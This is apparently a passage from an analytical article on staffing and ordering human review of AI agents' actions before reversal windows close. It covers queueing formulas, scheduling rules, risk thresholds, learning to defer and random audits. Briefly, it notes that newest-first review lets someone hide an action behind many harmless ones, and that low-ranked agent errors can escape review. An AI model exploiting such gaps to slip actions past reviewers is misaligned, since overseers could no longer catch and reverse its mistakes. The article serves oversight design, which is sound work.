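Kruk and colleagues derived approximations that work for many patterns of arrivals and service times, provided that utilisation is close to one. Let α be the standard deviation of the time between arrivals and β the standard deviation of service times. They combine the two into a single measure of variability, σ² = λ(α² + β²), and set θ = 2(1 − ρ)/σ². If D is the average deadline, then for a utilisation below one

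share of work late without discards ≈ e^(−θD)

share of work lost with discards ≈ e^(−θD) × (1 − ρ)/[ρ(1 − e^(−θD))].

At a utilisation of exactly one, the share lost with discards is approximately

σ²/(2D).

In the limiting model, the amount of unfinished work wanders at random between zero and D. At zero the server has no work left, and any work above D would miss its deadline, so the system removes it. At a utilisation of one, every level in between is equally likely, and the system loses work only at D. If D doubles, the amount of unfinished work is near D half as often, so the system loses half as much. Below a utilisation of one, unfinished work tends to drift back towards zero, so losses fall much faster as the window D lengthens.

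Kruk and colleagues tested the formulas in their billion-arrival simulations, at a utilisation of 0.98. Service took 1.96 time units on average, and the average deadline ranged from 5 to about 100 units. One set of simulations used exponential service times, and the other used equal service times. The formulas fitted the exponential case almost perfectly and slightly overestimated missed work when service times were equal.

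They reported that for long deadlines, discarding late jobs cut missed work by a factor of 40 to 50. With an average deadline of 100 units, their formulas give a factor of 42 for equal service times and about 31 for exponential service times, where the late share falls from 36% to 1.2%. The factor for exponential service times approaches 49 only at longer deadlines.

Their model differs from human review in having one server and applying deadlines to the end of service. The server also interrupts a job whenever a more urgent one arrives and later resumes it without losing time, whereas a person who switched like this would have to reread the earlier case. If all windows are equal, however, interruptions never occur, because no new arrival is more urgent than the action under review.

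The restriction to one server matters more for a small team. If the ten reviewers are treated as one person who works ten times as fast, the approximations give a late share of 44% without discards and a lost share of 4.1% with discards, compared with exact M/M/c figures of 36% and 2.7%. The approximations overestimate both shares mainly because they leave out the actions that a free reviewer can start immediately. They are more useful for showing how the miss share changes with variability and window length than for predicting the coverage of ten people.

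### How variable review times lengthen the wait

All the exact figures so far assume exponential review times. Two teams with the same number of reviewers, the same arrivals and the same average review time can still have very different waits if one team's review times vary more.

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula describes this exactly for a single reviewer with Poisson arrivals. Let s be the average review time and v the variance of review times divided by s². An arriving action waits for the reviews of everything ahead of it in the queue, plus whatever remains of the review under way. By Little's law, the queue holds λW actions on average, where W is now the average wait, and reviewing them takes λWs, or ρW. The reviewer is busy with probability ρ, and the review under way then has an average of s(1 + v)/2 left to run. So

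W = ρW + ρs(1 + v)/2, which gives W = [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × s(1 + v)/2.

The remaining time grows with v because an action is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one. Suppose nine reviews in ten are routine and take 3 minutes, while one in ten needs an investigation and takes 33. The average is still 6 minutes, but the reviewer spends 55% of working time on the long reviews. An action that arrives while the reviewer is busy waits an average of 9.75 minutes for the current review to end. If every review took exactly 6 minutes, that average would be 3 minutes.

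No equally simple exact formula exists for several reviewers. A common approximation multiplies the average wait in the M/M/c model by (1 + v)/2 and divides the rate at which long waits become rarer by the same factor:

P(W > D) ≈ C·exp(−2(cμ − λ)D/(1 + v)).

The table uses this approximation for the ten reviewers, and Boots and Tijms' formula for the share of actions missed with discards. Utilisation is 0.95 in every row.

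| Review times | v | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, ten reviewers | Late reviews, ten reviewers without discards | Miss share, ten reviewers with discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All exactly 6 minutes | 0 | 57 minutes | 5.0 minutes | 16% | 0.9% |
| Exponential, average 6 minutes | 1 | 114 minutes | 9.9 minutes | 36% | 2.7% |
| Nine in ten take 3 minutes, one in ten takes 33 | 2.25 | 185 minutes | 16.1 minutes | 49% | 4.7% |

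An operator who records only the average review time can't tell these three teams apart. The 33-minute reviews in the last row also always finish after the 20-minute reversal window closes, even if they start as soon as the action arrives. That team would spend more than half of its reviewing time on checks that couldn't lead to a reversal, while routine actions passed their reversal deadlines in the queue.

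## Which waiting action to review first

Nearly all the figures so far assume that reviewers take the oldest action first. Changing the order cannot increase the maximum coverage in overload, but it can change how much harm the missed actions cause. When some actions have shorter reversal windows than others, the order also affects how many the team misses.

### Six rules applied to one small queue

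Suppose six actions are waiting, one reviewer has just become free and no more actions arrive. The table lists the actions from oldest to newest. The latest useful start already allows for each action's review time. Expected harm is the chance that the action is a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do if left in place.

| Action | Latest useful start, minutes from now | Review time, minutes | Expected harm if missed | Harm per minute of review |
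|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 8 | 6 | €100 | €17 |
| Supplier order | 14 | 6 | €600 | €100 |
| Meeting invitation | 2 | 3 | €20 | €7 |
| Price change | 10 | 12 | €1,000 | €83 |
| Account closure | 5 | 3 | €400 | €133 |
| Advertising campaign | 17 | 6 | €450 | €75 |

The reviewer finishes each review before choosing the next action and skips any whose window has closed.

| Rule | Reviews started in time, in order | Number | Expected harm missed |
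|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | Refund, order, campaign | 3 | €1,420 |
| Newest first | Campaign, price change | 2 | €1,120 |
| Earliest deadline first | Invitation, closure, refund, order | 4 | €1,450 |
| Highest risk first | Price change, order | 2 | €970 |
| Highest risk per minute of review | Closure, order, price change | 3 | €570 |
| Risk per minute of review, divided by minutes left | Closure, price change, campaign | 3 | €720 |

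Earliest deadline first achieves the best possible coverage, since no order starts more than four reviews in time. It also misses the most harm, because the reviewer spends the first three minutes on a €20 invitation and never reaches the price change. Highest risk first reaches the price change, but that review takes 12 minutes, and the account closure, which needs only a three-minute review, expires in the meantime.

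Ranking actions by harm divided by review time gives the best possible result here, but only because the price change can wait until minute 10. If its review had to start by minute 8, that rule would miss €1,120 of harm, while the last rule in the table, which also weighs urgency, would still miss €720. Both rules need an estimate of how long each review will take.

### Why earliest deadline first misses the fewest actions

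The proof is an exchange argument, which starts from any other schedule and improves it one swap at a time. The proof first assumes that all reviews take equally long and that no reviewer is idle while an action is waiting.

1. Find the first moment at which a reviewer starts some action, *i*, although another waiting action, *j*, has a window that closes sooner. If there are several such actions, let *j* be the most urgent.
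2. If the schedule also reviews *j* in time, at a later moment *u*, swap the two. Action *j* now starts earlier than before. Action *i* starts at *u*, before *j*'s window closes and therefore before its own does. Both reviews are still in time.
3. If the schedule never reviews *j* in time, review *j* in place of *i*. The team gains one action and loses at most one.
4. The two reviews take equally long, so no other review has to move.
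5. Repeat from the next departure from deadline order. No swap adds a miss, so the final schedule, which is earliest deadline first, misses no more actions than the original.

Step 4 fails if reviewers know in advance which reviews will be longer, because a swap can then delay everything that follows. If they don't know, the argument still works on average, since every waiting action is equally likely to need a long review.

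Kruk and colleagues use a version of this argument for a server that can interrupt a job and resume it later. Whenever the original schedule works on *i*, the new one works on *j*, until *j* is finished or expires. After that, the new schedule works on *i* whenever the original works on *j*. Because *i* has the later deadline, it can use any time that *j* could have used, so the pair loses no more work than before. If the original schedule leaves the server idle, the new one works on *j*. The result holds at every moment, not only on average, and for any pattern of arrivals.

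But it concerns lost work, not the number of lost jobs. Atar and colleagues list two results about the number of jobs, one by Panwar and Towsley and one by Panwar, Towsley and Wolf.

| Result | What earliest deadline first achieves | Deadline applies to | Interruptions | Service times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruk and colleagues | Least work lost | End of service | Allowed, at no cost | Any |
| Panwar and Towsley | Fewest customers lost | End of service | Allowed | Exponential |
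| Panwar, Towsley and Wolf | Most customers served in time, on average | Start of service | Not allowed | Any |

The last row is closest to human review, although it covers only one server with Poisson arrivals. It compares only rules under which the server never idles while someone is waiting. Without that restriction, a reviewer who expected a very urgent action could sometimes do better by staying idle for a minute. According to *Maximizing Service Reward for Queues with Deadlines* (2018), the proof also assumes that nobody knows a customer's service time when service begins. Kruk and colleagues describe Panwar and Towsley's model as having several servers, but Atar and colleagues describe it as having one.

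*Optimal Scheduling with Strict Deadlines* (Bhattacharya and Ephremides, 1989) also uses exchange arguments to prove similar results for messages that a single station must start sending before an "extinction" time. Under fairly general conditions, sending the message closest to extinction minimises the number lost over any period.

Earliest deadline first improves on first come, first served only when windows differ, because with equal windows the two rules give the same order. Suppose half of the actions in the running example have a 5-minute window and half have 15 minutes, with 95 arrivals an hour and a discard rule. If reviewers take the oldest first, the M/M/c model gives a miss share of 5.1%, compared with 2.7% when every window is 10 minutes. Almost all the missed actions have short windows, and they expire while reviewers check older actions that could have waited.

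Reviewing the action with the earliest deadline first should recover most of this loss. Kruk and colleagues' approximation for lost work depends only on the average deadline, and it fitted simulations in which deadlines varied widely. This suggests that the share of missed deadlines would be close to the 2.7% for equal windows.

### Where earliest deadline first fails

If some order can meet every deadline on a single processor, the earliest-deadline-first rule will too. *D-OVER*, a paper on scheduling in overloaded systems, credits this result to Dertouzos and notes that Locke later found that the rule performs very badly in overload.

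Always picking the most urgent job works badly on an overloaded processor because computing jobs usually have to finish by their deadline. The processor keeps starting jobs with too little time left, and the work is wasted when they expire. A reviewer wastes time in the same way by starting a 12-minute review seven minutes before the latest time it could finish and still lead to a reversal.

Discarding actions before their review starts prevents the worst of this, but at 125 arrivals an hour about a quarter of reviews still finish too late. An operator who can estimate review times could also discard any action whose review would probably take too long.

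Missing the fewest actions is also the wrong aim if some do much more harm than others. While the team can review every action before its deadline in any order, it can start with the most harmful without missing any. Once some deadlines must be missed, the operator has to choose between reviewing as many actions as possible and reviewing the most harmful ones.

### Reviewing the newest action first

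Under newest first, reviewers get to a waiting action only when one of them is free and nothing newer is waiting. At 125 arrivals an hour, actions come in faster than the team can clear them. In the M/M/c model, a waiting action has a 20% chance of never being reviewed and a further 4% chance of being reviewed only after its 10-minute window has closed.

The table compares coverage for the ten reviewers under the two orders.

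| Order of review | 95 arrivals an hour | 125 arrivals an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest first, no discards | 64% | Falls to zero |
| Oldest first, with discards | 97% | 80% |
| Newest first, no discards | 90% | 76% |
| Newest first, with discards | 93% | 78% |

In overload, reviewing the newest action first covers almost as many actions as reviewing the oldest first with discards, and most reviews start much sooner. When both orders use discards, the average reviewed action waits about one minute with newest first and 7.7 minutes with oldest first. Newest first therefore leaves the reviewer more time to finish, and the share of all actions reviewed in time for a reversal rises from 59% to 71%. Reviewing the oldest first but discarding actions after five minutes achieves about the same share.

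Reviewing the newest action first also works without a rule for discarding expired actions, because they fall to the back of the queue, where they don't delay other reviews. This order would suit an operator who has no reliable record of when each reversal window closes.

When capacity is sufficient, reviewing the newest action first misses more actions than reviewing the oldest first (7% compared with 2.7% at 95 arrivals an hour with discards). Under newest first, reviewers in a short rush let older actions expire while they check new ones that could have waited, then run out of work when the rush ends. An operator could avoid most of these extra misses by reviewing the oldest first in normal conditions and switching to the newest when waits approach the length of the window.

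Under newest first, whether an action gets reviewed depends on what arrives just after it. When a faulty agent makes a long run of changes, reviewers are most likely to miss the first ones, where the error may have begun. Someone could also try to hide an action by following it with many harmless ones.

### What a reviewer loses by not knowing the future

A reviewer must choose which action to review next without knowing what will arrive later. Computer scientists measure the resulting loss in value by comparing an "online" rule, which uses only information about jobs that have already arrived, with a clairvoyant scheduler, which has information about all the jobs in advance. *Competitive On-Line Scheduling* defines a rule as having a competitive factor of *r* if it obtains at least *r* times the best possible value, whatever jobs arrive.

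*On the competitiveness of on-line real-time task scheduling* proves that no online rule can guarantee more than one quarter of the value available to a clairvoyant scheduler. The result covers a single processor that can interrupt jobs, where a job is worth its running time if finished and nothing otherwise. The paper also presents a rule, TD1, that achieves one quarter, so this is the best possible guarantee.

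A single reviewer is nine minutes into a 10-minute review when a 20-minute case arrives that has to start at once. Switching wastes nine minutes of work, but staying gives up a case worth twice as much. If the reviewer switches, an even longer case may arrive just before the second review ends, and if the reviewer stays, there may be no more cases all day. Any fixed rule leads to a bad choice for some sequence of arrivals.

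The guarantee is weaker still if some jobs are worth more per minute than others. If *k* is the highest value per minute divided by the lowest, the best possible guarantee is

1/(1 + √k)².

A review rule that doesn't know which actions will arrive later can guarantee preventing at most 1/(1 + √k)² of the harm that a rule with full knowledge of future arrivals could prevent, where k is the ratio of the highest to the lowest harm prevented per minute of review. This limit is one quarter when k = 1. In the six-action queue, harm per minute of review ranges from about €7 to €133, so k is about 20 and the limit is about 3%. Koren and Shasha's D-over algorithm achieves this limit.

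No such guarantee exists for the number of jobs finished on time, which is closer to coverage. Baruah, Haritsa and Sharma (1994) showed in *On-line scheduling to maximize task completions* that any online rule can do arbitrarily badly on this measure in the general case. For example, a reviewer who never interrupts a review could start an hour-long case just before twenty 3-minute cases arrive one after another, each needing immediate attention, and would then complete one review when 20 were possible. Refusing the long case would be no safer, because the reviewer would complete none if nothing else arrived.

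These are worst cases, and the rules perform much better when arrivals are random. At 125 arrivals an hour with equal windows, oldest first with discards almost reaches the 80% ceiling, which even a clairvoyant team could not exceed without favouring short reviews. The bounds matter more to an operator who wants to promise a minimum level of coverage, especially if someone who knows the review rule can choose when actions arrive.

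Longer windows and spare capacity both help. In *Scheduling for overload in real-time systems*, Baruah and Haritsa point out that the one-quarter bound assumes deadlines can be arbitrarily tight, and they present an algorithm that does better when tightness is limited. In *Performance Guarantee for Online Deadline Scheduling in the Presence of Overload*, Lam and To (2001) found that earliest deadline first with a simple admission rule is optimal if the processors are moderately faster. This suggests that extra capacity can make up for a review team not knowing which actions will arrive later.

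### Ranking classes by harm and review time

Operators often sort actions into classes, such as refunds and access changes, and rank the classes. *The cμ/θ Rule for Many-Server Queues with Abandonment* (Atar, Giat and Shimkin, 2010) derives a ranking for overloaded queues. Here, *c* is the hourly cost of keeping one customer waiting, not the number of reviewers. As before, μ is the number of services one server completes per hour, but now for a particular class. Each waiting customer leaves at rate θ, so average patience is 1/θ.

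Moving one reviewer to a class lets the team complete μ more of that class's reviews an hour, so in a steady overload, μ fewer of its actions expire each hour. Each waiting action expires at rate θ, so the class's queue must be shorter by μ/θ actions, which saves cμ/θ an hour. The team should therefore give priority to the class with the highest cμ/θ.

If each expired action also causes harm γ, the reviewer prevents a further γμ of harm an hour, and the index becomes cμ/θ + γμ. In after-the-fact review, most of the harm usually comes from missing an action rather than from the wait. If the wait causes no harm (c = 0), the index is γμ, the harm one reviewer can prevent per hour, and it no longer depends on the length of the window.

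The table applies this to the ten reviewers at 125 arrivals an hour. The average review still takes 6 minutes.

| | Refunds | Access changes |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals per hour | 100 | 25 |
| Review time | 4.5 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Reviewers needed to check them all | 7.5 | 5 |
| Harm per missed action, γ | €200 | €400 |
| Index, γμ | €2,667 an hour | €2,000 an hour |

If the team reviews refunds first, it checks all of them and half of the access changes. It misses 12.5 access changes an hour, at a cost of €5,000. If it reviews access changes first, it misses 33.3 refunds an hour, at a cost of €6,667. A missed access change does twice as much harm as a missed refund, but a reviewer can check almost three refunds in the time one access change takes. The team also checks a larger share of all actions with refunds first, 90% compared with 73%.

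The full index can mislead an operator who counts only waiting costs. Suppose every waiting action costs €60 an hour, and the average window is 10 minutes for refunds and an hour for access changes. The indices are then €133 for refunds and €300 for access changes, so access changes come first. Refunds rank lower because they leave the queue quickly and stop adding to its cost. This makes sense in a call centre, where a caller who hangs up is no longer waiting. But a mistaken refund still does harm if its window closes before review, so the operator has to include that harm in γ.

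Atar and colleagues proved that the rule is optimal for long-run average cost in an overloaded system with many servers and exponential patience. It is not necessarily optimal over a limited period. They did not establish how well it works without overload, and they expected that other patience distributions might require priorities that change over time. *Dynamic Scheduling of a Multiclass Queue in the Halfin-Whitt Regime* (2023) gives conditions under which the rule is not optimal, even with two classes that take equally long to serve.

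The proof therefore doesn't cover fixed windows. *Dynamic Scheduling of Multiclass Many-Server Queues with Abandonment* (Long, Shimkin and colleagues, 2020) extends the theory to many other patience distributions, but its assumptions also exclude windows that are all the same length. This gap matters less when only missed actions cause harm, because the number missed in the fluid model is arrivals minus completed reviews, whatever the window lengths. Ranking by γμ should therefore still work in a long overload.

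Finding the best order is much harder when each class has its own fixed deadline. Van Mieghem (2003), in *Due-Date Scheduling*, called the exact problem intractable and proposed simpler rules based on the longest queue or the largest delay.

### When low-ranked actions never get a review

Strict priority does little harm while capacity is sufficient. Suppose a fifth of the 95 hourly actions are high-risk and are reviewed first, and reviews in both groups take 6 minutes on average. In the M/M/c model with discards, the high-risk actions wait less than 40 seconds on average and almost never expire. At least 3.4% of the other actions expire before review.

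In overload, strict priority can leave a whole class unreviewed. Suppose a team can review 100 actions an hour but 125 arrive, of which 40 are high-risk, 70 medium-risk and 15 low-risk. The team reviews all the high-risk actions, 60 of the medium-risk ones and none of the low-risk ones. Atar and colleagues acknowledge that their rule leaves the lowest classes unserved in this way.

This may be the right choice if the risk labels are accurate, but the operator will never find out whether they are. Agents whose actions always rank low could also make the same mistake indefinitely without anyone noticing.

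Reserving one of the ten reviewers for low-risk actions lets the team learn whether the low-risk label is correct. The team would then check 10 of the 15 low-risk actions each hour, and 50 medium-risk ones instead of 60. If a missed medium-risk action costs €50 and a missed low-risk one €5, the reserve raises expected harm by €450 an hour.

Another common remedy is ageing, which raises an action's priority the longer it waits. It works poorly when windows are short and equal. Suppose reviewers treat each medium-risk action as if it had arrived four minutes earlier. In the overload above, medium-risk actions wait nearly 10 minutes, so a low-risk action would have to wait nearly 14 to overtake them, but it expires at 10. Ageing would help if low-risk actions had a longer window, say 30 minutes, because they could then reach the front before expiring.

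Long and colleagues propose setting a target number of servers for each class and sending each free server to the class furthest below its target. This rule adjusts as reviewers become free, unlike a fixed reserve, but the operator has to work out the targets in advance.

One simulation tested a mixed rule in a hospital emergency department with five levels of urgency. The two most urgent levels always went first, and a changing priority score decided the order among the other three. The department had capacity for 100 patients at once, but enough patients arrived to fill about 134 places. Strict priority by level would have left the least urgent level, 39% of all arrivals, with almost no treatment. Under the mixed rule, the two most urgent levels had almost no queue, and patients at every other level still received treatment.

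The simulation assumed that patients become less likely to leave the longer they wait, whereas a fixed reversal window closes all at once. An operator could still use the same basic design, giving strict priority to the few most harmful classes of action and a guaranteed share of reviewer time to the rest.

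## Which actions to send for review at all

Besides choosing the order of review, an operator can keep most actions out of the queue and send people only the ones that look risky. The aim then changes from reviewing as many actions as possible to catching as much harm as possible.

Harm coverage is the share of all expected harm that comes from actions whose review starts within the usable window. Suppose the agents now take 400 actions an hour, four times what the ten reviewers can check, and 20 of those actions are equally harmful mistakes. A program gives every action a risk score and sends the 80 highest each hour to the reviewers. At that rate, a queue with a discard rule misses 0.3% of what enters it, so reviewers check about 20% of all actions however the program scores them, but harm coverage depends on how many of the 20 mistakes are among the 80 actions sent.

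| How the program picks 80 of the 400 actions | Mistakes among the 80 | Harm coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Good risk score | 18 | 90% |
| At random | 4 | 20% |
| Poor risk score | 1 | 5% |

A risk score that measures the wrong thing does worse than choosing actions at random. Suppose the score is higher for unusual actions, and a faulty agent issues the same wrong refund 19 times an hour. The refunds look routine, so they stay out of the queue, and reviewers spend their time on rare but harmless actions.

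Good scores exist for a similar problem in security, where automated detectors raise far more alerts than analysts can read. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ranked 9,186 network alerts, 44 of them caused by a simulated attack. A weighted combination of five simple rules, tuned on other datasets, put 43 of the 44 in the top 10%. Ranking by the severity label put an average of 28.6 there, and a random 10% would contain about four.

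### How many actions to send

Sending more actions for review catches more mistakes in principle, but it also lengthens the queue. If actions arrive as a Poisson process and their scores are independent of one another, the selected actions also form a Poisson process, so the earlier formulas apply to them. The table assumes a good score, oldest-first review and a discard rule.

| Actions sent per hour | Share of harm in the actions sent | Miss share in the queue | Harm coverage |
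|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 0.3% | 89.7% |
| 90 | 91.5% | 1.4% | 90.2% |
| 100 | 92.5% | 4.7% | 88.2% |
| 125 | 94.5% | 20.1% | 75.5% |

The last 25 actions in the bottom row account for only 2% of the harm, but sending them for review makes many riskier actions miss their deadlines. Reviewers would lose less if they took the riskiest waiting action first, but they would still gain little from the extra actions.

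A fixed review threshold won't stay optimal for long, because the agents' activity varies. One that sends 90 actions in an average hour will send too many when the agents are busy and leave reviewers idle when the agents are less active.

### A threshold that moves with the backlog

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, work out how the threshold should move. In their model, software either decides a task itself or passes it to a team of people. The system's state consists of *q*, the number of tasks waiting or under review, and θ, the software's current reliability. Each task arrives with a risk score *s* between 0 and 1.

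If the software decides the task, the operator pays the expected cost of an error, c_auto(s, θ), and the queue stays as it is. If a person decides it, the operator pays a review cost, c_h, and the queue grows by one. Let V(q, θ) be the expected future cost from a given state. Passing the task to a person is the cheaper choice when

c_auto(s, θ) ≥ c_h + [V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)].

The term in brackets is the shadow price of a place in the queue, meaning the extra cost that one more task imposes on everything else. No one pays this cost directly, so a rule that compares only the error cost with the reviewer's wage leaves it out and will send too many tasks for review.

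The shadow price rises with the backlog because an extra task adds to the waiting cost until the reviewers next catch up, which takes longer when the queue is already long. Error costs rise with the risk score, so a higher shadow price raises the risk threshold for sending an action to review.

In Wang and Rachev's numerical example, a review costs 2, and an error on a task with score s costs 50s² on average when the software is reliable. That average doubles to 100s² when the software has degraded, perhaps because its inputs no longer resemble its training data. The table shows the threshold at three illustrative shadow prices and the share of tasks above it under the paper's distribution of scores.

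| Shadow price | Threshold, reliable software | Tasks sent to people | Threshold, degraded software | Tasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 66% | 0.14 | 80% |
| 6 | 0.40 | 23% | 0.28 | 46% |
| 16 | 0.60 | 4% | 0.42 | 20% |

If the shadow price stays the same, the threshold falls when the software degrades, because each task left to the software is more likely to go wrong. But the shadow price may rise, because the operator can expect a larger number of risky tasks to need a place in the queue soon. At a threshold of 0.40, degradation raises the error cost from 8 to 16, so the threshold falls only if the shadow price rises by less than 8.

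Wang and Rachev deal with this by assuming that the error cost rises at least as much as the shadow price for every score and every backlog. Their own example probably breaks that assumption. A task with a score of zero costs nothing in either state, so under the assumption the shadow price could not rise at all. The result needs only the weaker condition that the error cost rises more than the shadow price at the old threshold, and an operator would have to check that for each system.

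Their tasks also have no deadline, although the penalty for each one grows as it waits. With a reversal window, adding an action to the queue does harm mainly by pushing other actions past their deadlines. That harm is close to zero when a reviewer is free. In a steady overload, it is roughly the expected harm of the action that loses its place.

### When no threshold is safe

An operator can always shorten the queue by raising the threshold, but may have set a limit on how much risk to leave to the software. Wang and Rachev define the highest threshold that stays within this limit in each reliability state, and every task above it has to go to a person. The required capacity is the average of this compulsory work across the states, weighted by how often the software is in each one.

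If the required capacity is below what the team can complete, some policy keeps the risk within its limit and the queue from growing indefinitely, but no policy can do both if the required capacity is above that level.

In their example, 10 tasks arrive each minute, five reviewers can each complete 1.2 a minute, and the software is degraded 20% of the time. Suppose the limit requires reviewers to see every task scoring above 0.3 when the software is reliable and above 0.2 when it is degraded. Reviewers must then see 4.2 tasks a minute in the reliable state and 6.6 in the degraded one, or 4.7 on average. The team can complete 6 a minute, so the queue grows during each degraded spell and shrinks afterwards. At 13 arrivals a minute, the average would be 6.1, which is more than the team can complete, so the operator would need more reviewers or fewer tasks whatever threshold it chose.

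The boundary is too loose for review against a reversal deadline, because it requires only that the queue stays finite. With 95 compulsory reviews an hour, the ten reviewers in the running example would be inside the boundary, yet 36% of those reviews would start too late if there were no discards, and some would never happen if there were.

### Problems in the simulation

Wang and Rachev compared three policies over 10,000 simulated minutes. The first used a fixed threshold, which they say they chose by searching for the lowest total cost. The second varied with the backlog but used average reliability. The third, computed as the optimal policy, varied with both backlog and reliability.

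| | Fixed threshold | Backlog only | Backlog and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 58.37 | 27.00 | 26.05 |
| Average queue | 0.22 | 5.78 | 6.14 |
| Severe errors | 40.85% | 4.65% | 2.54% |

Taken at face value, the figures show that responding to the backlog brings 97% of the saving. Responding to reliability lowers the cost by only another 4% but nearly halves severe errors.

The paper's figures are inconsistent, however. It gives the team's capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, but five reviewers at 1.2 a minute can complete only 6. The text attributes "massive queues" to the fixed threshold, but the table shows an average of 0.22 tasks. A review takes 50 seconds on average, so by Little's law at most 0.26 tasks a minute reached a person, or 2.6% of arrivals. The reviewers were idle more than 95% of the time. The fixed policy was expensive because it left almost everything to the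 software.

A search for the lowest-cost threshold should not have ended there. With the stated parameters, a fixed threshold of 0.27 would send 4.9 tasks a minute to the team. The total cost would be about 22 a minute, made up of about 9.2 for errors, 9.7 for reviews and 3.3 for waiting. The same calculation gives 58 for a threshold of 0.65, close to the reported cost of the fixed policy, so the units appear to match. The best policy can't cost more on average than a fixed threshold, so 26.05 is not the minimum for the model as the paper describes it.

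The reported saving of 55% is therefore unreliable, and a well-chosen fixed threshold may come much closer to the optimum. The escalation condition does not depend on the simulation.

### Sending the actions that a person would judge differently

Wang and Rachev assume that the operator already knows how risk scores translate into errors, but in practice much of that knowledge comes from the reviews themselves. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study a system that has to learn while its reviewers are busy. Their setting is a social platform, which has too many posts to review them all. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

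When a post arrives, the software can detect only its type, such as a text post with a sensitive word. It immediately decides whether to keep or remove the post and whether to add it to the review queue. A reviewer who reaches the post sees its true harm and corrects the first decision if necessary. Each post has a lifetime, after which nobody views it and a correction is worthless. Unlike with a reversal window, the value of a review declines gradually over this lifetime, since a review halfway through still prevents half the harm.

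The system can lose in three ways:

- Classification loss comes from misjudging a whole type, for example by keeping posts that are harmful on average.
- Idiosyncratic loss comes from individual posts that differ from their type. It remains even when the software has learned the type perfectly, and only a review can remove it.
- Delay loss comes from the queue, because admitting one post holds up others.

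Lykouris and Weng show why it can waste reviews to send people the posts whose predicted harm is close to zero, as platforms often do because they consider these the hardest to call. Suppose 30% of the posts of one type do 4 units of harm in each period they stay up, and the other 70% do 1 unit of good. Keeping them all causes an average loss of 1.2 a period (0.3 × 4), and removing them all causes a loss of 0.7 (0.7 × 1), so the software should remove them. Over a lifetime of 10 periods, a review saves 7 units on average. Posts of another type are equally likely to do 0.1 units of harm or of good in each period. Their predicted harm is exactly zero, but a review saves only half a unit over the same lifetime.

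The BACID algorithm admits a post for review if its idiosyncratic loss over its lifetime, multiplied by a fixed weight, exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. With a weight of one, it would admit the first type while fewer than seven such posts were waiting, and the second type only when none were. The queue length replaces the shadow price, so the algorithm needs no forecast of arrivals or staffing. It then chooses the type to review next mainly by which has the most posts waiting.

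BACID's guarantee limits its regret, the gap between its average loss and that of an idealised planner with the same reviewers and full knowledge of each type's harm. If there are K types and the longest lifetime is ℓ periods, BACID's regret grows no faster than √(Kℓ), even when arrivals and staffing vary. Relying on the software alone, or sending everything to reviewers, can produce regret that grows in proportion to ℓ. If the longest lifetime rose from 100 periods to 400, BACID's bound would double, while the regret of the two simple policies could quadruple. No deterministic policy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √ℓ. These growth rates have unspecified constants, so they cannot be used to calculate a particular team's harm coverage.

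The choice of planner to compare the algorithm with also matters. Lykouris and Weng describe a case in which all the posts arrive early and all the reviewers start after the posts' lifetimes have ended. Total capacity matches total arrivals, so a planner who ignores timing appears to lose nothing, even though no policy could review any post in time. They therefore compare the algorithm with planners who must match reviews to arrivals within limited time windows. An operator whose agents work overnight and whose reviewers start at nine would make the same mistake by comparing only the daily totals of actions and review capacity.

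### What the system learns from selected reviews

The operator also uses the labels from reviews to judge and retrain the risk score. If reviewers see only high-scoring actions, those labels are a biased sample. With the poor score in the first table, reviewers find one mistake in every 80 actions. From that 1.25% error rate, the operator might conclude that the agents were doing well, when the true rate is 5%. Retraining on those labels would not fix the score, because no one labels the faulty refunds.

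A common remedy in machine learning is optimism, in which the system treats an uncertain type of post as if it were as risky as the evidence allows, sends it for review and learns from the label. Lykouris and Weng prove that optimism alone is inefficient here because it accounts only for the benefit of a review for the current post, not for how the label would improve decisions about later posts of the same type.

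OLBACID, the learning version of the algorithm, adds a second route into review. When the software is too uncertain about whether to keep or remove a type of post, it puts one in a special queue that reviewers serve first. That queue never holds more than one post, so learning cannot use up the team's time. Assigning a fixed group of people to labelling instead wastes capacity whenever there is little to learn and the main queue is full.

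OLBACID directs its labels to types that it knows are uncertain. A random audit covers mistakes that no one suspected, because every action has a known chance of selection whatever its score. Suppose the operator adds four random actions an hour from the 320 that the program doesn't send. The load rises from 80 reviews an hour to 84, and the miss share from 0.3% to 0.6%. Each audited action stands for 80 others, so

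estimated mistakes = mistakes found among the actions sent + 80 × mistakes found in the audit.

With the poor score, 19 of the 320 unsent actions are mistakes. An eight-hour day of audits has an 86% chance of finding at least one, and two days have a 98% chance. Over a 40-hour week the audit would find nine or ten mistakes, which implies that more than 700 were missed. Reviewers found 40 among the actions sent.

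Ruling out a problem takes longer. If a week's 160 audited actions contain no mistakes, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate among unsent actions is below about 3/160, or 1.9%, which still allows six mistakes an hour. Four weeks without a mistake would lower the limit to about 1.5 an hour. If an error occurs once in 10,000 actions, the audit would find about one example every 14 months. For errors that rare, the operator would do better to sample the most damaging kinds of action more heavily and give each sampled one less weight in the estimate to correct for the oversampling.

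An audit does not need to meet the reversal deadline, since a late review still produces a label. Reviewers can leave audits for a quiet hour, as long as the program picks the actions at random beforehand. If reviewers took whatever was at hand in quiet hours, the sample would leave out the agents' behaviour at busy times.

### How well rankings work in practice

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested a small language model for security work on 1.59 million alerts from simulated company networks. He combined the alerts into 47,064 groups, of which 1,621 belonged to labelled attack events, and set a review budget of about 25% of the groups. Ranking the groups by the model kept 6.0% of the labelled groups in the review queue. Ranking them by number of alerts kept 42.4%, and choosing at random would have kept about 26%.

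A much larger model did little better, at 7.8%. The models saw only the type of alert and a rough count, and Mayoral-Vilches limits his conclusion to rankings made from that information. The measure may also overstate the damage, because one attack can produce many groups and an analyst might need only one of them. A mid-sized model that kept 7.8% of the labelled groups still kept 30 of the 48 attack stages.

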